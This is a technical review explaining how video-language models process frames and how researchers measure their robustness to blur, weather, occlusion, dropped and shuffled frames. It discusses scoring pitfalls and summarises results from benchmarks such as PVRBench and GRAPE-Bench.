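# How video-language models cope with corrupted, missing and reordered frames

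## How does a model read a video, and how can the video be damaged?

A video-language model takes video and text together, either to match them or to produce text about the video. In video question answering, the model answers a question about a clip, often by choosing among options. In text-to-video retrieval, it ranks clips by how well they match a written query. Researchers mostly test models on both tasks with clean footage, but real footage can have motion blur, fog, dirty lenses, compression artefacts and gaps where the network connection failed.

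Researchers test how much this matters by deliberately damaging videos and measuring how far the model's score falls. Sometimes the score barely falls, perhaps because the other frames supplied what was lost, because the model never used the order and timing of events, or because the questions never required it to. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know what the model receives, which is much less than the full video.

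### From file to answer

Most recent work on video question answering uses Video-LLMs. These are built on a large language model that receives encoded frames and writes an answer. *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, 2026) splits the process into four stages: select the frames, encode them, convert the result into a form the language model accepts, and process it together with the question. For example, a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames to select from.

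Software first decodes the compressed file into 300 full pictures. Frame sampling then picks a few for the model, usually at even intervals. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists a limit of 32 frames for LLaVA-OneVision and 8 for Video-LLaVA, both open models. Eight frames from ten seconds is one every 1.25 seconds, so an event that lasts half a second has about a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of them. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that "no encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

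The number of frames also varies between models on the same clip. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) reports a median of 22 frames per clip for Molmo2 and 10 for Qwen3-VL on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about time. Two models tested on the same video may therefore have received quite different evidence.

The encoder, typically a vision transformer, then cuts each frame into square patches and computes a vector of features for each patch. A frame of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 1,024 patches. A connector then reduces the amount of data. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a small network compresses each block of two by two patch features into one visual token, a vector that the language model processes much as it would a piece of a word (Qwen, 2025). The 1,024 patches become 256 tokens. The previous model, Qwen2.5-VL, also merges every two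 consecutive frames at the start of encoding, according to *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in time. At that study's rate of two frames per second, the ten-second clip becomes 20 frames, then 10 merged pairs, then 2,560 tokens. Other designs use far fewer tokens, with LLaMA-VID keeping as few as two per frame.

The tokens also need a time marker. Many language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position number, so that the interaction between two tokens reflects the distance between them. The Qwen models use separate position numbers for time, height and width. In Qwen2.5-VL, the time number was tied to actual time in the video, which produced very large and widely spaced numbers for long videos. Qwen3-VL instead puts the time in ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group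 of frames. The language model receives the frames, timestamps and question as one sequence and generates the answer one token at a time.

### Retrieval: two vectors and a ranking

A retrieval model usually ranks clips without writing an answer. One encoder turns the clip into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the system ranks clips by how similar the two vectors are. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these two-branch models, along with some that let video and text features interact before the comparison. One of the two-branch models, FIT (Frozen in Time), splits a clip into four segments and takes one random frame from each, so it ranks a ten-second clip using four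 frames.

The standard score is R@K, "recall at K": the share of queries for which the correct clip appears among the top K results. If $r_q$ is the rank of the correct clip for query $q$, and there are $n$ queries, then

$$\text{R@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} \mathbf{1}[r_q \le K].$$

With 1,000 clips in the collection, as in the usual test split of the MSR-VTT dataset, random ranking gives an R@5 of 0.5%. Damage lowers R@K only when it pushes the right clip out of the top K. If a test damages every clip in the same way, the clip vectors may all shift in a similar direction, so the ranking can stay much the same even when the vectors change a lot. Multiple-choice accuracy can be similarly insensitive to damage, because the right option's lead over the others can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer.

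### Where time gets in, and where it drops out

The video encoder is the earliest place where information can pass between frames, but doing this takes a lot of computation. Attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, compares tokens in pairs, so encoding $T$ frames of $N$ patches separately takes about $TN^2$ comparisons, while attention across all frames at once takes $(TN)^2$, which is 32 times as many for 32 frames. Many systems therefore run an image encoder on each frame by itself. Wu and colleagues describe this approach as computationally light and semantically strong, but it leaves temporal modelling to later parts of the system.

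Position codes and timestamps also tell the model about frame order, and so does the language model's own attention. In most language models attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on tokens that came before it. Later frames can therefore draw on more of the clip than earlier ones, so frame order affects what the model computes even without a position code. *Causality Matters* (2025) tested this with yes-or-no questions whose correct answer flips when the video runs backwards, and measured how much each frame contributed to the model's answer. Reversing the frames inverted the pattern of contributions, even when each frame kept its original position number.

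That does not hold for every model. In Molmo2, the video tokens attend to each other in both directions, and when Rahman reversed the frames but kept each frame's original position number, Molmo2's answers followed the order of those numbers. Qwen3-VL, which is causal throughout, described the reversed event. Rahman also found that frame order was barely detectable in the tokens as they entered the language model and emerged only in its middle layers. Anyone who tests a model by shuffling frames therefore has to decide whether the timestamps and position numbers move with the frames or stay where they were.

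As for losing time, sparse sampling discards whatever happened between the chosen frames. Averaging discards the order of what is left. If $v_t$ is the vector for frame $t$, the mean

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

is the same for every ordering of the frames. A system that encodes each frame separately and then keeps only this mean would be perfectly robust to shuffling. It would also be unable to tell a person sitting down from the same footage of that person played backwards. The mean softens damage too, since one ruined frame among eight carries an eighth of the weight. Actual designs differ in how much they average. *VideoWeave* (2026) describes the early Video-LLM Video-ChatGPT as aggregating spatial tokens across frames, whereas Tarsier passes the sequence of frame embeddings to the language model.

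### Five kinds of damage

Corruption here means untargeted degradation of the input, not an attack optimised against a particular model. The corruptions in the literature fall into five groups.

Pixel noise and blur are the oldest and simplest kinds of damage. Shot noise imitates the grain a camera sensor produces in low light. Schiappa and colleagues use four kinds of noise and three of blur. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 9,800 questions for Video-LLMs, applies Gaussian noise and motion blur to the frames of each clip.

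Weather, lighting and occlusion disturbances come from the scene or the lens. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduces PVRBench, a benchmark that adds disturbances such as fog to footage of streets, rooms and drone flights. It does this by multiplying each frame by a mask, which combines a map of the affected pixels with a map of how strongly the effect hits each one. Some of the masks take depth into account. PVRBench has 12 types of disturbance, including camera motion, which also arises during filming.

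The third group, compression and transmission damage, arises after filming. INFACT re-encodes clips at a low bitrate to imitate what video platforms do to uploads. Even a small loss of network data can damage several frames, because codecs rebuild many frames from their neighbours and an error can spread.

Frames can also go missing, freeze, change order, or come from a different video. Schiappa and colleagues imitate a buffering live stream by freezing the video on random frames for random durations. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) drops or shuffles frames at random, with a probability of 0.2. *VideoSTF* (2026), a study of models that get stuck repeating themselves, replaces two frames of a clip with frames from a different video.

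The last type of damage is shuffled or reversed order, which leaves every frame intact. Schiappa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shuffling. "Jumbling" cuts the video into segments and shuffles the frames within each one, which disrupts fine motion. "Box jumbling" keeps each segment whole and shuffles the segments, which disrupts the order of events.

Reordering needs to be handled separately from noise. Tolerable noise is a label-preserving change, meaning that the right answer stays the same, and a good model should still give it. Shuffling is label-preserving for "What colour is the car?" but not for "Did the car stop before the light changed?", because it removes the evidence about order that the second question depends on. A model that keeps its old answer to such a question is doing something wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffle and reverse only clips whose questions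 depend on order, and they count a changed answer as the good outcome. A single robustness average over noise and shuffling would mix tests where the answer should stay the same with tests where it should change.

### How severe, and for how long

Most benchmarks apply each corruption at several severity levels, commonly 1 to 5, where a higher level means more noise, a wider blur or a lower bitrate. The 90 visual perturbations of Schiappa and colleagues are 18 kinds of damage at five levels each. He, Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, use a continuous scale, and let it differ from frame to frame:

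$$\tilde f_i = D_i(f_i, \delta_i), \qquad 0 \le \delta_i \le 1,$$

where $D_i$ is the kind of damage that hits frame $f_i$, and a severity $\delta_i$ of 0 leaves the frame untouched while 1 destroys all its information.

A severity level describes how much the tester altered the picture, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's score will drop. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which works with still images, found that the loss in score did not grow with every step up in severity in 30.2% of cases on one dataset (MMBench) and 56.1% on another (MMMU-Pro). Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions. Level 3 fog and level 3 blur share a number because someone picked the parameters that way, so if models handle one better than the other, the difference partly reflects those choices.

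For video, how the damage is spread over time probably matters more than how strong it is. Independent corruption is drawn separately for each frame, so some frames may stay clean. Coherent corruption, such as fog or a dirty lens, persists across frames. If a model receives eight frames and each independently has a one-in-five chance of being unreadable, 6.4 frames stay readable on average, and the chance of losing all eight is about three in a million. If instead one clip in five has a smear over the whole lens, the share of bad frames across the dataset is the same, but the affected clips have no clean frames.

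Much of the standard noise falls between these cases. Schiappa and colleagues apply noise, blur and camera effects frame by frame, at a set severity. Every frame is damaged, but random grain varies between frames, so a detail that is illegible in one may be legible in another. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) argues that perturbing each frame separately neglects the dependencies between frames that distinguish video from a set of images. The masks in PVRBench avoid this problem because they stay coherent over time.

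The effect of damage also depends on whether it comes before or after sampling. A half-second dropout in the original file may fall entirely between two sampled frames and leave the model's input unchanged. Rahman's interventions avoid this problem because they act on exactly the frames each model receives.

### Where these tests came from

The practice began with still images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a version of a standard image classification test with 15 computer-generated corruptions at several severities. They tested how classifiers cope with ordinary damage, whereas earlier robustness research had concentrated on worst-case attacks. They found that relative corruption robustness barely changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers. Yi, Yang and colleagues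 (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, applied the idea to action recognition, the task of naming what happens in a clip. Their benchmarks, Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, have 12 corruptions at five severities, and six of the corruptions are temporal, which image tests could not include. Their main finding was that transformers withstood corruption better than convolutional networks, and that robustness rose with model capacity and the amount of computation. Training on noisy examples, a common remedy for image models, did not reliably help. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* later tested six models on four datasets and also found transformers consistently more robust.

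The difference between the two source datasets also matters to why scores hold up. Kinetics has everyday action classes, many of which can be recognized from a single frame. If the frames of a clip of someone playing the guitar are shuffled, the guitar is still visible in every frame. Something-Something V2, the source of Mini SSV2-C, has actions that consist of a change over time, such as pushing a cup from left to right. If that clip is reversed, the cup moves from right to left. A model that ignores order could therefore do well on many Kinetics classes however the frames are arranged, but it should struggle to tell such opposite actions apart on Something-Something V2, even when the footage is clean.

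## How is robustness scored, and when does a good score mislead?

Most robustness scores start from two numbers: a model's result on clean videos and its result on the same videos after damage. Schiappa and colleagues compare the two in two ways. If $R_c$ is the clean score and $R_p$ the score under perturbation $p$, both in percent, absolute robustness is

$$\gamma^a_p = 1 - \frac{R_c - R_p}{100}$$

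and relative robustness is

$$\gamma^r_p = 1 - \frac{R_c - R_p}{R_c} = \frac{R_p}{R_c}.$$

On both scales, 1 means that the damage cost nothing, and anything above 1 means that the model did better on the damaged videos.

Absolute robustness makes weak models look good. A retrieval model that finds the right clip for 10% of queries can lose at most 10 points, so its absolute robustness can't fall below 0.90, even if it finds no correct clips once the video is damaged. Its relative robustness would then be 0, which is a fairer description. But relative robustness is still a ratio of two totals, so it doesn't show which answers changed or how many of the answers that stayed correct were guesses.

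Papers also report drops in either percentage points or percent of the original score, sometimes without saying which. He et al. found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on PVRBench fell from 0.51 to 0.33. That is a drop of 18 percentage points, or 35% of the original score, and the paper's headline figure is 35%. A reader who mistook this for percentage points would think accuracy had fallen to 0.16. The same paper reports gaps between training methods of 6 to 9% "absolute", which means percentage points.

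### Following each answer

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It gets 60 right on clean video and 50 right on corrupted video, including 45 that it gets right on both.

| | Right on corrupted video | Wrong on corrupted video |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on clean video** | 45 | 15 |
| **Wrong on clean video** | 5 | 35 |

Absolute robustness is 0.90 and relative robustness is 50/60, or 0.83. In both, the 5 answers that became right hide 5 of the 15 that became wrong. Resist Rate, which Yang and colleagues introduced with INFACT, looks only at the questions the model got right to begin with. If $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ on clean video, $a_i^p$ its answer after the change, and $y_i$ the right answer, then

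$$\mathrm{RR}_p = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[a_i^p = y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = y_i]}.$$

Resist Rate here is 45/60, or 0.75. It cannot exceed relative robustness, because it leaves out answers that became right, and it can be much lower. With the same totals of 60 and 50, between 10 and 50 questions could be right both times, so Resist Rate could range from 0.17 to 0.83. Some papers report the complement. The "Weak Flip Rate" in *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (2025) is the share of originally right answers that the perturbation turns wrong, which is 0.25 here.

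Resist Rate can also mislead, because it ignores the 5 gains and attributes every lost answer to the corruption, including those that any small change would have made wrong. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, found that merely reordering the answer options on clean input changed about 6% of models' answers. A Resist Rate slightly below 1 may therefore have little to do with the corruption.

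Then there is guessing. A model that could see nothing at all would still get about 25 of the 100 questions right, for a relative robustness of 0.42. To correct for this, subtract the chance level $c$ from both scores:

$$\frac{A_p - c}{A_c - c} = \frac{50 - 25}{60 - 25} = 0.71,$$

where $A_c$ and $A_p$ are accuracy on clean and corrupted video. One way to read this: if the model either knows an answer or picks at random, it knew about 47 answers on clean video and 33 on corrupted video, and 33 is 71% of 47.

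Even this is often too generous, because models rarely guess at random. They have a language prior, meaning what they can guess from the question and general knowledge without the video. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, gave models the questions without the videos, and GPT-4o reached up to 50% on Video-MME and NExT-QA, two widely used tests. If the model in the example could also get 50 right without the video, its fall from 60 to 50 would mean it had lost everything the video contributed, yet its relative robustness would still be 0.83.

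### Can people still answer?

All of these scores are valid only if the damaged clip still contains the answer. If it doesn't, a drop in accuracy is not a failure of the model, and any correct answer must have come from a guess or from some cue outside the damaged evidence, so it doesn't show robustness. The only way to check is to have people look at the damaged clips.

Kang and colleagues checked whether people could still interpret the damaged inputs in a test that alters the text, pictures and sound of 273 questions. Annotators judged 19,944 damaged picture and sound variants and kept 80.5% of them as interpretable. They kept 97.8% of the variants with visual noise but only 53.0% of those with occlusion, because heavy occlusion often covered everything that mattered. Without the check, nearly half of the occlusion results would have come from clips that people couldn't make sense of.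 However, the remaining occluded clips are probably the ones where the patches happened to miss the important part, so the test may now understate how much occlusion hurts.

A clip rated interpretable may still have lost the information needed to answer the question. In a sample under the most harmful visual corruption, people scored 87.3%, against 96.7% on clean input, and the original answer was still defensible for 92.4% of the variants. Kang and colleagues therefore also subtract the human drop from the model drop, using only variants where the original answer still holds. On those variants, models lost 11.0 points under the same corruption and people lost 2.2, which leaves 8.8 points that the difficulty of the clips doesn't explain. Milder damage can leave almost all clips answerable, as in Yang and colleagues' audit of INFACT, where people judged at least 98.5% answerable under each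 of five types of corruption.

### When the answer should change

A good model should keep its answers when noise is added to the frames, but change them when the frames are shuffled and the question depends on order. A model that gives the same answer after such a shuffle must be relying on something other than the order of the frames, such as an assumption about the order in which people usually do things.

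The Temporal Sensitivity Score, also from INFACT, therefore counts answers that move. Over a set $S$ of order-sensitive questions, it is

$$\mathrm{TSS}_p = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[a_i = y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[a_i^p \ne y_i]}{\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[a_i = y_i]}.$$

On any fixed set of questions, the Temporal Sensitivity Score is 1 minus Resist Rate. If the 100 questions in the example were all order-sensitive and the corruption were shuffling, the same answers would give a score of 0.25. That would be a poor result, since the model kept three quarters of its right answers after shuffling removed the evidence for them.

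A test that treats shuffling as noise can rank worse models above better ones. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* counts steady accuracy on dropped and shuffled frames as temporal robustness. By that standard, small open models such as ShareGPT4Video-8B did best, with scores that rose slightly after the disruption, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet fell. The paper suggests that the Claude models may rely more on precise temporal understanding. If so, their drop should count in their favour on questions about order.

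A high Temporal Sensitivity Score can also mislead. It counts any change from the original answer, so a model that is confused by any disturbance looks sensitive to time. A model that picked one of four options at random after every edit would score 0.75. One remedy is to also shuffle the clips for questions that don't depend on order. When Yang and colleagues did this, Qwen3-VL-8B changed 28% of its correct answers on order-sensitive questions and 9% on the others. The 9% is roughly how often disturbance alone makes the model change a correct answer, so only the 19-point difference is good evidence that it uses order.

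Reversed clips allow a stricter check when the new right answer is known. If the scene changed "from A to B", the reversed clip shows it changing from B to A. Rahman scores each answer against both the original and the reversed label. A model that follows the reversed video picks the new answer, while one that the reversal merely disrupts also spreads its answers over the wrong options. Shuffled clips rarely allow this check, because frames in random order usually don't show an event that would make any answer correct.

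### Why did the score hold?

Suppose a model's score barely falls on damaged clips, and people can still answer the questions about them. The evidence may have survived in other frames, the model may never have used it, or the question may have been answerable without it. The last two are closely related, because a model can be reliably right without the evidence only if the question can be answered some other way. But the remedies differ, because the second is a problem with the model, which would need different training, while the third is a problem with the test, which would need better questions.

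The simplest control is to remove the video and see whether models can still answer the questions. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), ten models scored between 83% and 98% on answerable questions with the video and between 24% and 42% without it, so a language prior can't explain most of their right answers. But this control doesn't show how much of the video the models needed, and one frame might have been enough.

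Giving the model a single frame tests whether it needs more than one. Rahman compares blank frames, one frame repeated, and the full video. On TempCompass, accuracy was about 0.2 higher with the full video than with a single frame, for both Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. This gain shows that having several frames matters, but not that their order does. On questions about speed, the full video added 0.11 for both model families, while shuffling it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 for Qwen3-VL and 0.05 for Molmo2. The choice of single frame also matters, since the first frame can reveal which event came first.

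To find out whether other frames supplied the lost evidence, the tester has to remove that evidence from every frame. Dropping some frames isn't enough, because the remaining ones may still show the answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) instead draws six frames from only the first or only the second half of the clip, which removes everything that happened in the other half.

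Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, show how much a robustness score can depend on how many frames are altered. They trained small models to name the objects behind each answer and mark them with boxes, typically on two of the 16 frames. On NExT-QA, blacking out those boxes turned 2.3% of right answers wrong, barely more than the 2.1% for boxes of the same size in random places. But the objects were visible on 14 of the 16 frames, so the models could still see them elsewhere. When the researchers blacked them out on every frame, 10.2% of right answers turned wrong, against 5.5% for the random boxes. These figures count a yes-or-no judgement on each option, and correct rejections of wrong options rarely changed. Counted by question, the model's chosen option changed in 35% of cases, against 20% for the random boxes. Redundancy between frames therefore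 explains some of the original stability, but most answers stayed the same even when the objects were blacked out on every frame.

The random boxes are as important as the removal itself. Without them, a model that any black patch upsets would seem to depend on the evidence, just as a jumpy model seems sensitive to time. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, call this control a placebo. They study models that say when an event happens in a video. For the query "another person is fixing a doorknob", they black out the frames from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds, where it happens, and then separately black out as many frames elsewhere. If $\ell(x)$ is the log-likelihood that the model gives the correct interval on the clean video, $\ell(x_E)$ its value without the evidence and $\ell(x_O)$ its value under the placebo, the measure is

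$$\psi = [\ell(x) - \ell(x_E)] - [\ell(x) - \ell(x_O)].$$

The score is zero for a model that reacts equally to the removal of evidence and to the placebo edit, however strongly it reacts. The placebo also mattered in training. When Jin and colleagues rewarded a model only for losing confidence without the evidence, it learned to lose confidence after any edit.

Testing whether a model uses frame order requires questions that depend on order, and many benchmarks contain few of them. Feng and colleagues sorted the questions of seven benchmarks using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A question counted as answerable from text if both models were right without the video, as not needing order if both were right with the frames in order and after two shuffles, and as temporal if either was right in order but wrong after shuffling. On Video-MME, 31% of the questions were answerable from text, 30% didn't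 need order, and only 14% were temporal. The rest fitted none of these groups. Even the 14% may be too high, because a question also counts as temporal if a model's answer merely happens to change after a shuffle. Other benchmarks depend more on order. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found TVBench, TempCompass and Vinoground much more sensitive to frame order than VITATECS.

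Because so few of the questions are temporal, an overall score can hide a complete failure on them. Feng and colleagues report that LLaVA-Video-72B scores 70.8% on Video-MME overall and 51.8% on the temporal questions. If shuffling the frames reduced the model to random guessing on every temporal question and changed nothing else, its overall score would fall by less than 4 points, to about 67%, and its relative robustness would still be 0.95.

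## How much accuracy does question answering lose to blur, weather, poor light and occlusion?

Blur, bad weather, poor light and occlusion usually lower a video model's accuracy by roughly a tenth to a third of its score on clean video. The loss depends on the model, the kind of damage and, to an awkward degree, the benchmark. PVRBench is the best place to start because its disturbances are coherent across frames.

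### How PVRBench disturbs a clip

He, Boo and Yoon built PVRBench from two existing sets of clean videos. UrbanVideo-Bench has 1,547 drone clips, some filmed over the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Zhaoqing and some made in simulators. VSI-Bench has 288 clips of indoor spaces such as kitchens and offices. PVRBench has about 51,000 questions and over 9,000 videos. That is about five times as many videos as the two sources combined, so the count must include several versions of each clip.

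Most of the drone questions concern navigation. Three types make up 54% of them: what the drone should do next, where a landmark lies relative to it, and how far along its route it is. About half of the indoor questions concern sizes and distances.

The twelve disturbances fall into four groups:

- lighting: dusk, night, overexposure and shadow
- camera motion: translation, zoom and rotation
- occlusion: static or moving objects in front of the scene
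- weather: fog, rain and snow

The mask for each frame $f_t$ combines the two maps described earlier: $B_t$, which is 1 for affected pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $C_t$, the strength of the effect from 0 to 1. He, Boo and Yoon write the mask and the damaged frame as

$$P_t = B_t \odot C_t, \qquad f_t' = f_t \odot P_t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. This can't be quite what the software does. It would multiply every untouched pixel by 0 and turn it black, and it could never produce fog, which makes dark pixels brighter. The intended operation is presumably a blend,

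$$f_t' = (1 - P_t) \odot f_t + P_t \odot e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is a picture of the effect itself, such as the pale grey of fog. Suppose the fog has a brightness of 0.9 and a strength of 0.5. A dark pixel of 0.2 then becomes 0.55 and a bright one of 0.8 becomes 0.85, so the contrast between them falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The edge is fainter but still there. A solid object in front of the lens has a strength of 1, and nothing of the original pixel survives.

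The masks also depend on the scene. The software uses depth to place an occluding object plausibly in the foreground, and in driving scenes it renders rain as refraction on the windscreen. Each video has one fixed set of masks, so every model gets the same corrupted video.

The paper's full equation includes frame shuffling because He, Boo and Yoon shuffle frames when they train models. They describe the benchmark's own disturbances as coherent over time, so its videos presumably keep their frames in order. If they don't, some of the losses below come from shuffling.

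### What the models lose

He, Boo and Yoon tested 16 models that had no special training against these disturbances. The table shows nine of the models. The "disturbed" column gives the average score across the four groups, and the last column gives the loss as a share of the clean score.

| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Occlusion only | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 11% |
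| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Video-R1-72B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Video-R1-7B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 25% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 35% |

Occlusion reduced accuracy the most for all 16 models. For any one model, the losses from lighting, camera motion and weather differed by at most 4 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, lost 16 points to lighting, 17 each to camera motion and weather, and 23 to occlusion.

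Accuracy on clean video is a poor predictor of these losses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1-7B are level on clean video but 8 points apart on disturbed video, a gap that a standard benchmark would not show.

Larger models seem to cope better with disturbed video, though the benefit varies by model family. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raises Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 6 points on clean video and 12 on disturbed video. For Video-R1, the same increase in size adds 7 points on clean video and 8 on disturbed video, so the large model loses almost as much accuracy to disturbances as the small one.

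Training a model to reason may also help. Video-R1 starts from Qwen2.5-VL and learns, partly through reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning before it answers. This could explain the 8-point gap between the two small models, but Video-R1 also trained on some 425,000 extra examples, and further training of any kind might have had a similar effect. At 72 billion parameters, its advantage on disturbed video shrinks to 4 points.

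The 35% loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be overstated, because He, Boo and Yoon list the model's clean accuracy as 0.51 in their main results but 0.43 in a comparison of training methods. If the lower figure is right, the model lost 23% of its clean score, about the same as many of the other models.

GPT-4o also rated the reasoning that models wrote before answering, from 0 to 5, on qualities such as consistency and recovery from the disturbance. The average score fell from 3.91 to 3.52 for Gemini-3-Pro and from 3.41 to 2.55 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These scores are much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. GPT-4o was one of the models under test, so it rated its own reasoning, and it may give higher scores to texts that resemble its own. The rating template also gives credit for awareness of the disturbance, but a model can mention fog and still reason badly about what is behind it. Without human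 ratings of the same texts, it is hard to know what a fall of 0.86 points means.

### Could a person still answer?

This matters most for occlusion, because an object in front of the lens can hide what the question is about. Kang and colleagues, whose human check was mentioned earlier, had to discard nearly half of their occluded variants.

He, Boo and Yoon state that their disturbances leave the questions answerable, but they do not mention checking this with people when they describe how they built the benchmark. When they varied the strength of the disturbances in training, they concluded that high strengths made some examples unanswerable.

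Some indirect evidence suggests that many questions remain answerable when the video is corrupted. Training with ROVA, the method that He, Boo and Yoon propose in the same paper, raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score under occlusion from 0.28 to 0.43, but its clean score only from 0.51 to 0.53. Training can't reveal what the obstacles hide, so much of what the original model got wrong was probably still answerable. A moving camera helps, since a smear on the lens covers different parts of the scene as the drone flies. But even the trained model scores 0.10 lower under occlusion than on clean video, and how much of that gap is due to the model will remain unknown until people are tested on the same clips.

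### Noise and motion blur

PVRBench does not include sensor noise or motion blur as such, but He, Choi and Yoon added both when they tested their frame-selection system, Robust-TO. They used the PVRBench software to damage the drone clips in five ways and asked four types of navigation question.

| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Gaussian noise | Glare | Occlusion | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
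| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.3% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.4% | 26.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9% | 17.0% | 16.6% | 18.9% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

Noise and motion blur lowered each model's accuracy by about the same amount, and occlusion again lowered it the most. Low light lowered it the least for every model. This ordering may just reflect how strong the testers made each effect.

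The clean scores are far below those on PVRBench, although some of the questions come from the same source. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 26.9% here and 51% on PVRBench. Yet as a share of the clean score, the average losses are almost identical in the two papers, at 35% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 21% for the 72-billion-parameter version and 14% for GPT-4o. The papers share two authors, the drone footage and the software that damages it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent work. Guessing could also account for a good part of a clean score as low as 26.9%, which makes any ratio hard to interpret.

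The largest drop in He, Choi and Yoon's results is 12.3 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under occlusion, yet they write that leading models lose 15 to 30 points under such conditions. Their range makes more sense as a percentage of the clean score. The previous section warned about this confusion of units.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.4 points on damaged clips. After ordinary fine-tuning on video examples from the Video-R1 dataset, it lost 7.8, while Video-R1 lost 4.3. So extra training on similar videos doesn't seem to fully explain Video-R1's smaller losses, and the reinforcement learning or the written reasoning probably contributes.

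Other recent tests of noise are harder to compare. Yang and colleagues keep the noise in INFACT weak enough for the content to remain clear, which makes the damage milder. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues include questions about noisy clips in their tests of 23 models, but their ranking combines these with captions for unfamiliar kinds of video. The ranking therefore can't show how much of the gap between LLaVA-Video-72B, in first place, and Claude 4 Sonnet, in 21st, is due to noise.

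### Newer models and everyday footage

Most of the models discussed so far are old, and drone navigation is an unusual task. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models, many of them from 2026, on more ordinary video. It applied eight kinds of damage to everyday clips from standard benchmarks, mainly Video-MME, NExT-QA and STAR, and four kinds of weather and darkness to driving videos. Each clip has three new questions of increasing difficulty, which each model answered for both the clean and the damaged version.

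Two of the twelve kinds are compression and transmission damage. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models for the other ten.

| Damage | Footage | Clean | Damaged | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass occlusion | Everyday | 80.8% | 60.6% | 20.1 |
| Defocus blur | Everyday | 81.6% | 67.5% | 14.1 |
| Wet lens | Everyday | 82.1% | 71.5% | 10.6 |
| Underexposure | Everyday | 80.7% | 71.1% | 9.6 |
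| Snow | Driving | 70.9% | 61.4% | 9.5 |
| Rain | Driving | 72.0% | 63.2% | 8.9 |
| Fog | Driving | 72.3% | 63.6% | 8.7 |
| Motion blur | Everyday | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 |
| Night | Driving | 72.1% | 65.7% | 6.4 |
| Overexposure | Everyday | 81.6% | 75.9% | 5.7 |

Glass occlusion, which imitates filming through partly obscured glass, lowered accuracy the most for all 23 models. This agrees with PVRBench, which used different models, clips and software. Defocus was second worst for 22 of the 23 and lowered accuracy twice as much as motion blur. This may be because an out-of-focus lens blurs every frame equally, while a shaking camera has steadier moments. But each kind of damage was tested at only one strength, so the motion blur may just have been weaker.

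Under glass occlusion, accuracy fell most on the easiest questions. It dropped by 27.1 points on questions about basic facts, such as whether something is present, and by 14.0 points on those that require combining several observations. He, Zhang and colleagues point out that models have less accuracy to lose on the hard questions because they score lower on them even with clean video, but the larger drop still shows that visual damage can impair performance on easy questions.

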